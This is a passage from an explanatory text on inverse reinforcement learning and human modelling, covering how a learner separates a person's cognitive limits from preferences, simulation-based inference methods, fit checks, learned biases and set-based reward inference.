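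Learners whose sense of similarity was closer to people's generalised better and did less harm while exploring. For example, suppose a learner tries reading a friend's diary and gets a low reward. If it regards this as similar to reading her messages, it will avoid both. If it groups actions by the objects involved, it may avoid buying her a diary and go on to read her messages. But the learners in this experiment received people's value judgements directly as rewards and didn't have to infer them from imperfect behaviour. The result supports giving a learner human-like concepts, but it doesn't show how the learner should discover that a particular person's concepts are different, as the child's are.

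### Telling a limit from a preference

When a limit on a person's thinking always keeps her from something she might want, the limit and a preference against that thing predict the same behaviour. If every bakery in town were behind an unlocked door, Alice could go to the franchise a thousand times and the learner would still not know whether she liked it. Several kinds of observation can help the learner distinguish the two explanations.

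- A situation where the limit makes no difference. Alice's first neighbourhood did most of the work in the example, because she could reach the bakery whether or not she knew about the doors. With the other two trips alone, the learner that allows for ignorance would put the probability that she prefers the franchise at about 64 per cent, and it would be wrong.

- A change in how hard an option is to find, with its value held constant. This is what the two mazes with stars do. A walker who wanted the blue star more would have taken it in both.

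- More time, or less. If a chess player loses her queen because she stops searching too soon, she should lose it less often in slow games. If she enjoys reckless sacrifices, the clock should matter less. The test can miss a limit that time doesn't cure, since a beginner might stare at the board for an hour without seeing the danger.

- What she does after the plan fails. A player who meets the second locked door and goes back to look for a key probably wanted what was behind it. This assumes that she hasn't changed her mind on the way.

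- Where she looks. An eye tracker might show that a driver never glanced at the ice, in which case she can hardly have chosen the route for the ice's sake. The reverse inference is weaker, because people can look straight at something and fail to take it in.

- Telling her. If someone shows Alice the open door and she still goes to the franchise, she probably prefers it. A learner has to do this carefully, because she may take the information as advice and go to the bakery out of politeness.

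Like the test with the donut's frying time, each of these relies on an exclusion restriction, meaning that the change must affect the limit but not the person's values. Effort raises a further difficulty. Alice could have found the open door by trying every building on the street, but she may have reasonably decided that good coffee wasn't worth it. In that case, her ignorance is partly her own choice. A machine would help her by telling her about the door, but not by sending her round the neighbourhood trying handles, even if she ended up with the coffee she likes best. To tell these cases apart, the learner needs to count the effort of searching and thinking among the things she cares about. A model that treats her limited search only as an error to correct will leave that effort out.

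## Fitting the model by simulation

A model of a person that includes what she notices, how long she searches and how much she minds the effort is a computer program. It can easily simulate her behaviour once the designer supplies a reward function and numbers for her limits. Inferring the reward function and limits from her behaviour is harder, because Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, and nobody can calculate one for most realistic programs.

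Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2020), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, trace the same difficulty through physics, epidemiology and neuroscience. The program takes many random steps that no observer sees. A simulated shopper may or may not notice the salad, and may lose patience early or late. The likelihood adds up every combination of hidden steps that could have ended in the observed behaviour:

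P(behaviour | parameters) = Σ P(behaviour, hidden steps | parameters)

The parameters are the unknown numbers, such as the reward of salad or the length of the search. With 20 hidden steps and four possible outcomes for each, the sum has about a trillion terms, whose values change with the parameters.

Simulation-based inference replaces this sum with counting. The learner runs the program many times with different parameters and counts how often each setting produces behaviour like the person's. This resembles mental simulation, except that the learner runs a model of the person's decision-making instead of using its own decision-making.

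### Keeping the runs that match

The best-known method is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). Suppose the learner wants to know how many moves ahead a chess beginner plans, and the beginner solves 11 of the 20 puzzles she tries. The learner has a simulator of players who plan only a limited number of moves ahead, and uses it as follows.

1. Draw values for the unknown parameters from the prior. Here the only parameter is planning depth, and depths of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely.

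2. Simulate a player with those values on the same 20 puzzles.

3. Summarise the simulated and the real behaviour in the same way, here by the number of puzzles solved.

4. Compare the two summaries by measuring the distance between them.

5. Keep the parameter values if the distance is within a chosen tolerance, and discard them otherwise. After many repetitions, the share of kept runs with each value approximates its posterior probability.

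Suppose the learner simulates each depth 1,000 times and keeps only the runs that solve exactly 11 puzzles. It keeps 20 runs at depth 1, 120 at depth 2 and 60 at depth 3. Dividing these counts by their total of 200 gives posterior probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The fractions of runs kept at each depth, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.06, estimate the three likelihoods without a formula for any of them. With 200 matches, the posterior estimate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.03, which more runs would reduce.

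The answer depends on what the designer counts as a match.

| What counts as a match | Matches at depths 1, 2 and 3 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 11 solved | 20, 120, 60 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Between 8 and 14 solved | 290, 740, 560 | 0.18, 0.47, 0.35 |
| Any number solved | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Exactly 9 of the ten easier puzzles and 2 of the ten harder ones | 1, 45, 4 | 0.02, 0.90, 0.08 |

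The first three rows differ only in tolerance. A looser tolerance keeps more runs but pulls the posterior back towards the prior, and at the extreme the player's results have no effect on the posterior. The last row uses a more detailed summary, which records the scores on easier and harder puzzles separately. Solving nearly all the easier puzzles and few of the harder ones is typical of someone who sees two moves ahead, so this summary makes depth 2 much more probable, but only 50 of the 3,000 runs match.

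ABC becomes exact for the chosen summary as the tolerance shrinks to zero. But measurements like reaction times almost never match exactly, and Cranmer and colleagues warn that the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the number of measurements. The designer therefore has to keep the summary short and guess which features of behaviour carry information about the parameters.

### When each run takes hours

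Three thousand runs are practical if each takes a millisecond, but *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016) used a model that took several hours per run. Xiuli Chen and others had designed it to describe how people look for an item in a drop-down menu. The menu has eight items in two groups of related words. The simulated user can look at any item, select the one she is looking at, or declare that the target isn't there. The model's parameters include how long each glance lasts and how likely she is to remember the menu's layout.

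The model assumes that she searches as well as anyone could within these limits, an approach called computational rationality. Researchers don't have to write down her strategy, but the computer has to find it by reinforcement learning over 20 million practice searches, and start again whenever a parameter changes. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues report that researchers in their field usually took such parameters from earlier studies and adjusted them by hand if the predictions were poor.

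Bayesian optimisation saves runs by choosing each one carefully. Gutmann and Corander (2015), in *Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference of Simulator-Based Statistical Models*, fit a smooth statistical curve to the mismatches found so far. At every setting of the parameters, including those not yet tried, the curve gives an expected mismatch and a measure of uncertainty. The next run goes to the setting with the lowest value of

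expected mismatch − η × uncertainty

where η controls how much the method favours unexplored settings. Suppose the curve predicts a mismatch of 3 for glances of 250 milliseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and a mismatch of 5 for glances of 400 milliseconds, with an uncertainty of 2. With η = 2 the scores are 3 − 1 = 2 and 5 − 4 = 1, so the next run uses 400 milliseconds. It looks worse at present, but less is known about it. Once the curve is good enough, the learner can use it to estimate how often any setting would fall within the tolerance, with no further runs.

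Gutmann and Corander tested their method on a model of how bacteria spread through day-care centres. It took 50 simulations to estimate the likelihood of each parameter, whereas the ordinary method had used 15,000 (300 at each of 50 values). Their method relies on small changes in the parameters producing small changes in the mismatch, and it is much harder to use with many parameters.

### Inferring rewards from a summary

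IRL normally assumes that the learner sees each action and the situation in which the person took it. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, study what it can infer when it sees much less than this. In their example, Alice can travel to work by several routes with different scenery. They ask whether a learner that knows only how long her commute took can infer anything about the scenery she prefers.

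The exact likelihood is a sum over every route she might have taken:

P(summary | rewards) = Σ P(summary | route) × P(route | rewards)

The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also tried two approximations. One simulates 1,000 routes and averages the probability that each would give the observed summary. The other is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), with Bayesian optimisation to choose which simulations to run.

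The first test used a grid with two or three kinds of terrain, each carrying an unknown penalty. A simulated walker started at the edge and took the best path to the centre. The learner saw only the walker's starting point and number of steps. On small grids, both approximations recovered the penalties about as accurately as the exact calculation, and they still worked on larger grids where the exact calculation was impractical.

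In one example with two terrains, the learner inferred the ratio of the penalties but remained unsure of their size. In Alice's case, it might learn that she dislikes the motorway twice as much as the industrial estate, but not how many extra minutes she would spend to avoid either. A method that returned only its best guess would have hidden this uncertainty. The test was favourable because the walker planned perfectly, as the learner assumed.

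The second test used data from real people. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fitted a version of the menu model to an earlier study of computer users, using only how long each search took and whether the item was in the menu. The best fit had glances lasting 260 milliseconds, a selection time of 50 milliseconds, and an 80 per cent chance of recalling the menu. Only the glance duration was well determined, because slow eyes with a good memory can give the same search time as fast eyes with a poor one.

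| Average per search | Fitted model | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Time, item present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Time, item absent | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Eye movements, item present | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Eye movements, item absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The times agree well, but the method chose the parameters to produce that agreement. The eye movements are a better test because the fit did not use them. The simulated users made about 40 per cent more eye movements than real users when the item was present and about a quarter fewer when it was absent, so the model seems to match the times partly through the wrong behaviour.

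This test also inferred less about values than the paper's title suggests. The researchers supplied the goal themselves, a reward of 10,000 for a correct answer minus 1 for each millisecond spent. The glance and selection times affect the reward through the time penalty, but they describe the user's eyes and hands more than her wishes. If a user had been idly reading the menu, the learner would have concluded that her eyes were slow.

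### Training once for many people

ABC with Bayesian optimisation has to start again for each new person. Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network on simulated people so that it can estimate a real person's parameters almost immediately. In the most direct version, neural posterior estimation, the computer draws parameters from the prior, simulates behaviour, and gives the network only the behaviour. The network outputs a probability for every setting of the parameters. Training adjusts the network to raise the average log probability it assigns to the parameters that produced the behaviour.

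The chess example shows why this produces a posterior. Among the 200 simulated players who solved exactly 11 puzzles, 20 had a depth of 1, 120 a depth of 2 and 60 a depth of 3. If the network's only input is the number of puzzles solved, it must give the same probabilities for all 200. If it gives each depth a probability of one third, its average score is −1.10. If it gives depth 2 a probability of 1, its average score is minus infinity, because some of the players had other depths. The best possible average is −0.90, which it gets by giving the actual proportions, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. For parameters that vary continuously, many networks use a normalising flow, which bends a simple bell curve into the shape of the posterior. No one needs to set a tolerance, and the network can learn its own summaries from the raw behaviour.

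A network trained this way has the prior built in, so the designer may have to retrain it if she changes her mind about which depths are common. Cranmer and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this, in which a network learns to tell which of two parameter settings produced some behaviour. If it is trained on equal numbers of players of depths 2 and 3, it should give a player who solved 11 puzzles a two-thirds chance of having depth 2. Those odds of 2 to 1 are the ratio of the two likelihoods, which the learner can combine with any prior.

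Computing the posterior quickly is most useful when a machine must act immediately. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) draws possible parameters from a network that estimates the posterior, then passes them to a second network that picks the best action for each. The paper deals with design problems, but a machine could use the same two networks to help someone whose preferences it is still learning.

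The network can also be used to model the person's actions, leaving the inference to standard methods. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) did this in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, for tasks such as sliding a puck to a target. The person sees the distance imperfectly, has expectations about where targets usually are, and dislikes both missing and effort. There is rarely a formula for the person's best action, so they trained a network to find it for a wide range of expectations, costs and noise levels. Training took 10 minutes. Drawing 20,000 samples from the posterior for a typical set of 60 attempts then took 10 seconds, and the results were close to the exact ones where those could be calculated.

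### A menu assistant that keeps up with its user

Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2022), in *Differentiable User Models*, wanted an assistant that could use the menu model while someone was searching. Earlier work they cite gave several simulation-based methods 700 hours of processor time each to fit this model once, and the methods had probably still not finished. Hämäläinen and colleagues instead trained a network on about 1,000 simulated users. One part of the network compresses a user's past searches into a short code, and another predicts her next action from that code.

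After nine complete searches by a new simulated user, the network predicted her actions with 95.5 per cent accuracy. A simulator given her true parameters scored 97.0 per cent, and a predictor that treated everyone as average scored 92.1 per cent. The network therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible gain from knowing the individual, but that gain was small because most of the simulated users had settled on similar strategies.

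Next the researchers had the assistant suggest a submenu in a two-level menu after the user had searched one without finding the target. The assistant cut the average search time from 4.8 seconds to 2.6, almost as much as an assistant that already knew the target. The network needed about 8 milliseconds for each action. Two competing methods that retrain their networks on each user needed over a second, which is too slow when people act about every 300 milliseconds. The users were simulated here too, so the experiment shows that the method is fast, but not that it would help real people as much.

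Hämäläinen and colleagues also trained the network on a faulty simulator that sent about 35 per cent of eye movements to random places. The network's accuracy fell to 86.5 per cent, still well above the faulty simulator's own 65 per cent. Mixing in data from the correct population raised accuracy. The faulty simulations helped only when there were fewer than 200 users from that population, and did harm beyond that. However, random errors are the easiest kind to average out, and the researchers say that systematic biases need further study.

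A more basic problem for a learner of values is that the code this network assigns to each user has no labels. The learner may be able to predict from it what a user will click without knowing how much she minds effort or whether she wanted the item at all. Hämäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't directly estimate parameters the designer has named in advance.

### One network for billions of models

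Psychologists usually fit more than one model. They might first assume that time pressure makes people less careful, then that it also makes them take in information more slowly. Each change normally means training a new network. *CogFormer* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to handle many models. The network takes in both the behaviour and a description of the model, including which parameters are fixed and which depend on the experimental conditions.

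The models describe a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence, with the person responding when the evidence reaches a threshold. Their parameters include how fast the evidence builds up and how high the threshold is. The models use response times as well as choices. *CogFormer* covers three families of these models, for decisions between two options, among several options, and along a continuous scale such as an angle.

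With 32 million simulations, its errors were within about 15 per cent of those from networks dedicated to a single model. Its estimates of individual parameters were well calibrated, but it was worse at capturing how the parameters depend on one another. A classifier could distinguish the posteriors of a version trained on one family from those of the dedicated networks about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This dependence between parameters matters in cases like the menu users, whose search times were consistent with slow eyes only if their memory was good.

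In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) then trained a larger version, CogFormerV2, on 192 million simulations. Training took 24.5 hours on one graphics processor and covered 14.6 billion versions of the models. The number is so large because the versions are combinations of a few choices within the same three families. They estimate that training a separate network for each version would take about 36.5 billion hours. On benchmark models, CogFormerV2's errors were 9 to 17 per cent larger than those of dedicated networks.

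It extends to new families less easily. After another 12.8 million simulations from a fourth family, its typical error on that family was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for dedicated networks. For a fifth family, Huang and colleagues could not recover a parameter for how much people discount an option they aren't looking at, and neither could a specially trained network. A learner would need that parameter to separate what someone likes from what they happened to look at.

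Neither version infers reward functions. Huang and colleagues suggest adding reinforcement-learning models in future, which would bring the method closer to IRL.

### Checking the fit

Three checks are standard, and each can reveal a different kind of failure.

To test parameter recovery, the designer runs the learner on the behaviour of simulated people whose parameters she knows, then compares its estimates with the true values. Recovery may be poor because different parameters produce the same behaviour, in which case she needs a different experiment or an extra assumption. It may also be poor because the network discarded information it needed, and she then needs a better network. Huang and colleagues could compare their network with a dedicated one, but they know of no general way to tell the two causes apart.

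A learner is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives an 80 per cent range for each of 1,000 simulated people, about 800 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 600 do, it is overconfident. CogFormerV2 did well on this test, with an average calibration error of about 2 percentage points across 1,000 randomly chosen models.

A learner can pass the calibration test without learning anything. If it ignored how the chess players played and always gave each depth a probability of one third, it would be perfectly calibrated, because a third of the simulated players have each depth. The designer should also check how much narrower the posterior is than the prior. Calibration also holds only on average over the simulated population, so the learner may still be overconfident about someone unusual.

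Both checks use the same simulator to generate the data and to interpret it, so if the simulator is wrong about people, the learner can pass both perfectly and still misread real people. Cranmer and colleagues make this point about all such checks they review.

The third check is to simulate people with the inferred parameters and compare their behaviour with that of real people. Huang and colleagues did this for three experiments, in which 72 people judged whether statements were true, 149 named the colours of words, and 12 judged the orientation of a stimulus. The fitted models reproduced the main patterns, but their predicted response times were off by about 110, 15 and 34 milliseconds respectively, with most of the error in the slower responses. They suspect that the error comes more from the models of decision-making than from the network. The comparison is most informative for behaviour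 that the fit did not use, such as the menu users' eye movements.

### What more simulation cannot supply

Simulation lets a designer use almost any theory of how people think, but she cannot use it to determine which parts of the theory describe values and which describe mistakes. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes, reward functions that predict the same choices have the same likelihood, and estimating the likelihood by simulation won't distinguish them.

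Straub and colleagues found a version of the problem in their own models, where a person's expectations and costs can be hard to separate. Someone who keeps sending the puck short may expect the target to be nearer than it is, or may dislike the effort of a harder push. A helpful machine should correct her only in the first case. Computational rationality assumes that people do as well as their limits allow, so it attributes whatever those limits don't explain to what people want.

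The two women in the canteen who pick cake equally often, one because she prefers it and one because it is at eye level, show how little the checks can help. If the designer's simulator includes both, the learner will keep about equal numbers of runs for each and give the two explanations about even odds, however many runs it makes. Parameter recovery would expose this ambiguity, because the learner would be just as undecided about simulated women whose preferences the designer knew. But if the designer never thought of the eye-level bias and simulated only women who choose what they like, with some noise, the learner would pass all three checks: it would recover the simulated women's preferences accurately, its confidence would be well calibrated, and its simulated lunches would match the real ones. It would still wrongly infer that the woman who wants salad prefers cake, and order cake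 for her.

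## Learning a person's errors from data

A learner might be able to allow for biases its designer never thought of, such as a shopper's tendency to choose from the shelf at eye level, if it can learn from data how people turn wants into actions. Behaviour alone is not enough to learn this, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour. Every method of learning people's errors therefore needs a further assumption, though it can be weaker than a list of specific biases.

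### Training a network to make the same mistakes

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. She underestimated the work, as people usually do. But a learner that models impatience as the only human bias might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

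Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner instead of listing biases. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its layers imitate repeated updates of the Bellman equation, but training sets their weights, so it can learn to plan badly in whatever way the person does. The learner can adjust either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the network's moves match the person's.

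The method assumes that the person plans in the same way in all similar environments. This excludes many strange planners, but not one who always seeks the lowest reward, so the learner could still infer the exact opposite of what the person wants. Its two versions add different normative assumptions to prevent this.

- Known rewards. The designer tells the learner what the person wanted in 7,000 tasks. The learner trains the network on those, then uses it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The normative assumption is in the labels, because wherever the person falls short of a labelled reward, the learner counts it as an error.

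- A near-optimal start. The network first trains on 7,000 simulated examples of perfect planning. The learner then watches the person in 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards, and adjusts the network and the rewards together. The normative assumption is in the network's starting point, which makes training likely to settle on an explanation in which the person plans fairly well. No separate penalty keeps the network close to perfect planning afterwards.

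Each task was a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated a perfect planner and five biased ones: a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one that overestimated the chance of the most likely outcome, and an underconfident one that underestimated it. They ran each with and without random noise. They scored a learner by planning perfectly for the rewards it had inferred and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward this earned. The table averages their results over the six planners in each group.

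| Learner | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learned without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Both learned planners beat both assumptions overall, but mostly by detecting whether the person was noisy. A designer who already knew which people were noisy could have picked the better assumption for each group and nearly matched the near-optimal start. Known rewards helped most with the two noisy discounters, giving scores of about 99 per cent, compared with 77 and 75 for a network that assumed noisy rationality. The near-optimal start scored 76 and 77 on the same two people, so it seems to have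 learned little about their impatience.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network outweighed the gain from learning the biases. When the person was perfectly rational, the exact planner recovered 98 per cent of the reward, and the two learned networks recovered 87 and 89 per cent. That comparison is fair for people whose behaviour has no noise. When the behaviour was noisy, the exact planner did badly because it had the wrong model of the person, and one that allowed for noise might have done much better. The networks dated from 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected better ones to narrow the gap.

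The learner trained without the near-optimal start made the best predictions but inferred nearly the worst values. On grids with the same rewards but new walls, it predicted 72 per cent of a perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the learner with the near-optimal start. It predicted best for all twelve people, so a designer who judged the learners by their predictions would have chosen it. Yet the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum for each of the twelve, as if it made no difference whom it had watched.

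Shah and colleagues caution that they used simple simulated tasks and no real people. They also say it is a very strong assumption that a person has the same biases in every task, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, someone who plays chess impatiently may save patiently for retirement. No real person could show a learner 8,000 complete policies without changing how she plans along the way. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about bias.

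### Expecting the same mistake again

A learner needs much less data if it starts with a good idea of what human errors look like. These errors are known to recur. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but she takes A four days in a row. A noisy-rationality model treats these as four independent errors and still predicts B on the fifth day.

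Their alternative applies the noisy-rationality formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person draws a policy once and sticks to it, so each action she takes is evidence about which policy she has and what she will do next. Suppose she either always takes route A, always takes route B, or chooses by tossing a coin every morning, and these policies are worth 0, 2 and 1 in total. With β = 1, the learner at first gives route A a probability of 21 per cent. The probability rises to 71 per cent after she takes A once and 93 per cent after she takes it four times.

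A real task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes the situation and 1,000 random numbers. Each set of numbers represents a different simulated person with her own habits. They trained the network to produce people who do well and who differ from one another. They then simulated 50,000 such people and trained a second network to predict each person's next action from her past ones. This requires no human data, but the designer has to supply the reward function and an assumption about how consistent people are before rewards are considered. A setting that favours consistent people best predicted what real people did.

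Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The recordings covered three kitchens. Noisy rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other human players, although it had only the current game, about three minutes long, from which to learn a player's habits. For each kitchen, they show a player who repeats the same inefficient action whenever the same situation comes up. Their model learns to predict that action, while noisy rationality continues to predict a more sensible one.

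Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot cooks to work with partners simulated by each model. The robots trained with the new model did better in all three kitchens, though their partner in the test was a network imitating people. Surprisingly, robots that remembered what their partner had done earlier in the game did hardly any better than those that didn't. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that robots with this memory are harder to train, but the result leaves some doubt about how much a robot gains by adapting to one person's habits.

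The players' goal was known, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave inferring rewards to later work. Their model would change what a learner can infer about values from repetition. Suppose the woman in the canteen, whom the learner thinks 90 per cent likely to prefer salad, has either a cake habit or a salad habit, and the one she prefers is worth 2 more to her in total. Her first slice of cake still raises the probability that she prefers cake to 45 per cent, but further slices don't change it, because she made only one choice. This keeps the learner from becoming certain because of a habit, but the learner must see her in a different situation to find out more.

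The model still assumes that people are usually close to optimal, so it assigns a low probability to a habit that loses a lot of reward. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes the smaller change of letting β vary between situations. This can represent someone who is careless at one junction and careful at the next, but her mistakes at each junction would still be random.

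### Why hard decisions reveal more

A learner can infer nothing about a person's values from some decisions, even when the person makes no errors. For example, no official would quarantine a traveller after an infallible test for a dangerous disease came back negative. If the traveller has symptoms but no test result, officials will disagree about whether to quarantine them, and a learner can infer from each decision how that official weighs public health against freedom of movement. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, work out how much a learner can infer from decisions made under this kind of uncertainty.

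Their main example is a doctor in an emergency room who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. She assigns a harm of c to treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c to failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected harm is c × (1 − q) if she treats and (1 − c) × q if she doesn't. Treating is therefore the better choice whenever q is above c. To infer c, the learner only has to find the probability above which she treats. If she treats patients at 12 per cent but not at 8 per cent, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12, and she considers a missed heart attack roughly 7 to 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

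To estimate c to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (p × ε) decisions

where p measures how common patients near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many patients are near the threshold, the learner needs about 740. If the diagnosis is always certain, p is 0 and no number of decisions will do.

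The method also works despite some systematic errors. Suppose the doctor only has time to check blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows this, it calculates each patient's probability from those two measurements and finds the switch as before, with about as many decisions. If it doesn't know which measurements she uses, it may have to infer them too. Halving the error can then take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many, and the proof requires a further technical condition on how the rules for different measurements overlap.

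These theorems require the learner to know the true probabilities, and a correct decision must always be better than a wrong one. Their main normative assumption is that the doctor makes the best possible use of whatever information she considers. Suppose she thinks a missed heart attack is 3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so that c is 0.25, but she overweights small chances, as in prospect theory. With n = 0.5 in the formula for distorted probabilities, she acts as if a 10 per cent chance were 25 per cent, so she treats everyone whose chance is above 10 per cent. The learner would infer that she thinks a missed heart attack is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell leave such distortions to future work.

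### People who are still learning the task

So far we have assumed that the person's way of planning stays fixed while the learner watches. But people get better at a new task as they do it, and a film viewer may not know how much she likes documentaries until she has seen a few.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that watching someone learn can reveal more about their preferences than watching someone experienced. If one button usually gives an apple and another usually gives a banana, an experienced person shows her taste by the button she presses, but her choice shows nothing if each button gives either fruit half the time. A beginner who presses a button at random and gets an apple tends to press it again if she likes apples and switch if she doesn't. Her reaction reveals her taste even when both buttons have the same odds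 and she is wrong to look for a pattern.

They also simulated people crossing a slippery grid with a hole and two squares of unknown reward. There were 25 possible reward functions, so the learner initially gave the true one a probability of 4 per cent. Beginners, who were still learning, revealed more about the rewards than experienced people when both were noisy (β = 2), and less when both were reliable (β = 10). When the learner treated a beginner as experienced, the probability it gave the true reward function was barely above 4 per cent after 181 attempts. Wrong assumptions about how the beginner learned did less harm. In one set of tests, the learner used the wrong model of how she spread the credit for a reward over her earlier actions, but it still usually gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent.

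Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording them, which researchers commonly do. Leaving early attempts out of the data prevents the learner from misreading them, but it also leaves out evidence that a better model could have used.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is about what a machine can guarantee when it infers a person's preferences without knowing exactly how she learns. If the machine assumes only that her losses from inexperience fade, it can learn no more than her favourite option, because she may always make the same choice. A woman who only watches thrillers may like nothing else or may like every genre equally, and she loses nothing in either case. The machine can guess that her favourite is whatever she chose last. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a machine that acts on this guess loses at most 1 more in total than she does. This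 guarantee is limited because the machine repeats all her early mistakes one step later.

A learner that assumes her choices approach noisy rationality can estimate the whole reward function from how often she picks each option:

reward of an option = (ln of its share − average ln share) / β

If she watches 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, then with β = 1 the inferred rewards are about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early choices distort the shares, but they matter less as she makes more choices. If her own estimates improve fast enough, the upper limit on the learner's average error roughly halves each time the number of choices quadruples. This limit is higher when she rarely picks some option. The learner must also know β.

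### Keeping every reward function that fits

It may seem enough to know that a person's decisions are nearly the best possible, without knowing how she errs. But Laidlaw and Russell point out that in the doctor's case this would leave c undetermined even with unlimited data. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, accept that such knowledge gives no single answer. They collect behaviour from several imperfect people, and the designer states the most that each could have fallen short. The learner keeps every reward function for which, for each person,

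best possible total − this person's total ≤ stated shortfall

Suppose two cooks each make a soup and a loaf. Ann salts her soup but burns her loaf, and Ben bakes a good loaf but forgets the salt. Salt in the soup and a good loaf are each worth 1, so each cook falls 1 short. If the designer tells the learner that each cook falls short by at most 1, the learner can infer from Ann's cooking that a good loaf is worth no more than 1, and from Ben's that the same is true of salt. This is consistent with the true values, but also with neither salt nor a good loaf mattering. It is even consistent with people wanting bland soup and burnt bread, since each cook could then also have made one mistake worth 1.

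Kim and colleagues therefore add a second assumption when they need a single answer. The designer chooses a baseline clearly worse than the people observed, and the learner picks the reward function under which those people outperform the baseline by the most on average. If the baseline is a novice who forgets the salt and burns the loaf, the learner picks the true values.

They prove that adding people never enlarges the set of candidate reward functions, and that the true reward function stays in the set as long as the stated shortfalls are large enough. If the people vary enough in what they get right, the learner can recover rewards that explain the best policy, even though nobody in the group comes close to it.

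In one test, simulated people crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each person knew only one. The error was how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the inferred rewards. This error fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with 20. With a method based on noisy rationality, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the pooled trips, in which almost everyone ignored almost every shortcut. In another test, five simulated people each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and got the others wrong. A small language model trained on their work preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 32 per cent for the method based on noisy rationality, while chance would give 50 per cent.

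The designer often won't know the shortfalls. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high limits on them and lowering these while checking performance, but limits that are too low rule out what the person actually values. If the designer said that Ann fell short by at most 0.5, the learner would have to conclude that burning the loaf is a loss of at most 0.5.

The table compares this approach with the ways of learning or modelling a person's errors.

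| Method | Data needed | Assumption about the person | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, known rewards | Many tasks, most with known rewards | Makes the same errors in other tasks | Misreads her where her errors differ |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | Many tasks, no known rewards | Plans almost perfectly | Takes a strong bias for a preference |
| Prior over whole policies | The reward function and a few minutes of behaviour | Is consistent, and rarely has costly habits | Expects a very poor player to do better |
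| Set of all compatible rewards | Behaviour of several people with different strengths | Falls short by no more than a stated amount | Excludes the truth if the amount is too small, settles little if it is too large |

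## Using a language model as a stand-in for people

The methods so far model human decisions using a designer's theory or behaviour in one kind of task. Another option is to use a language model, a network trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Its structure is quite unlike a brain's, but much of that text describes what people do and why, and engineers can train the network further on records of real choices. A learner can use the network to infer a person's values only if the network's predictions change correctly when the person's assumed goal changes.

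### Ten million choices

The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model, and wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text. The experiments contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants learn which kinds of tree grow best in two gardens. The transcript gives the instructions, then describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points she got.

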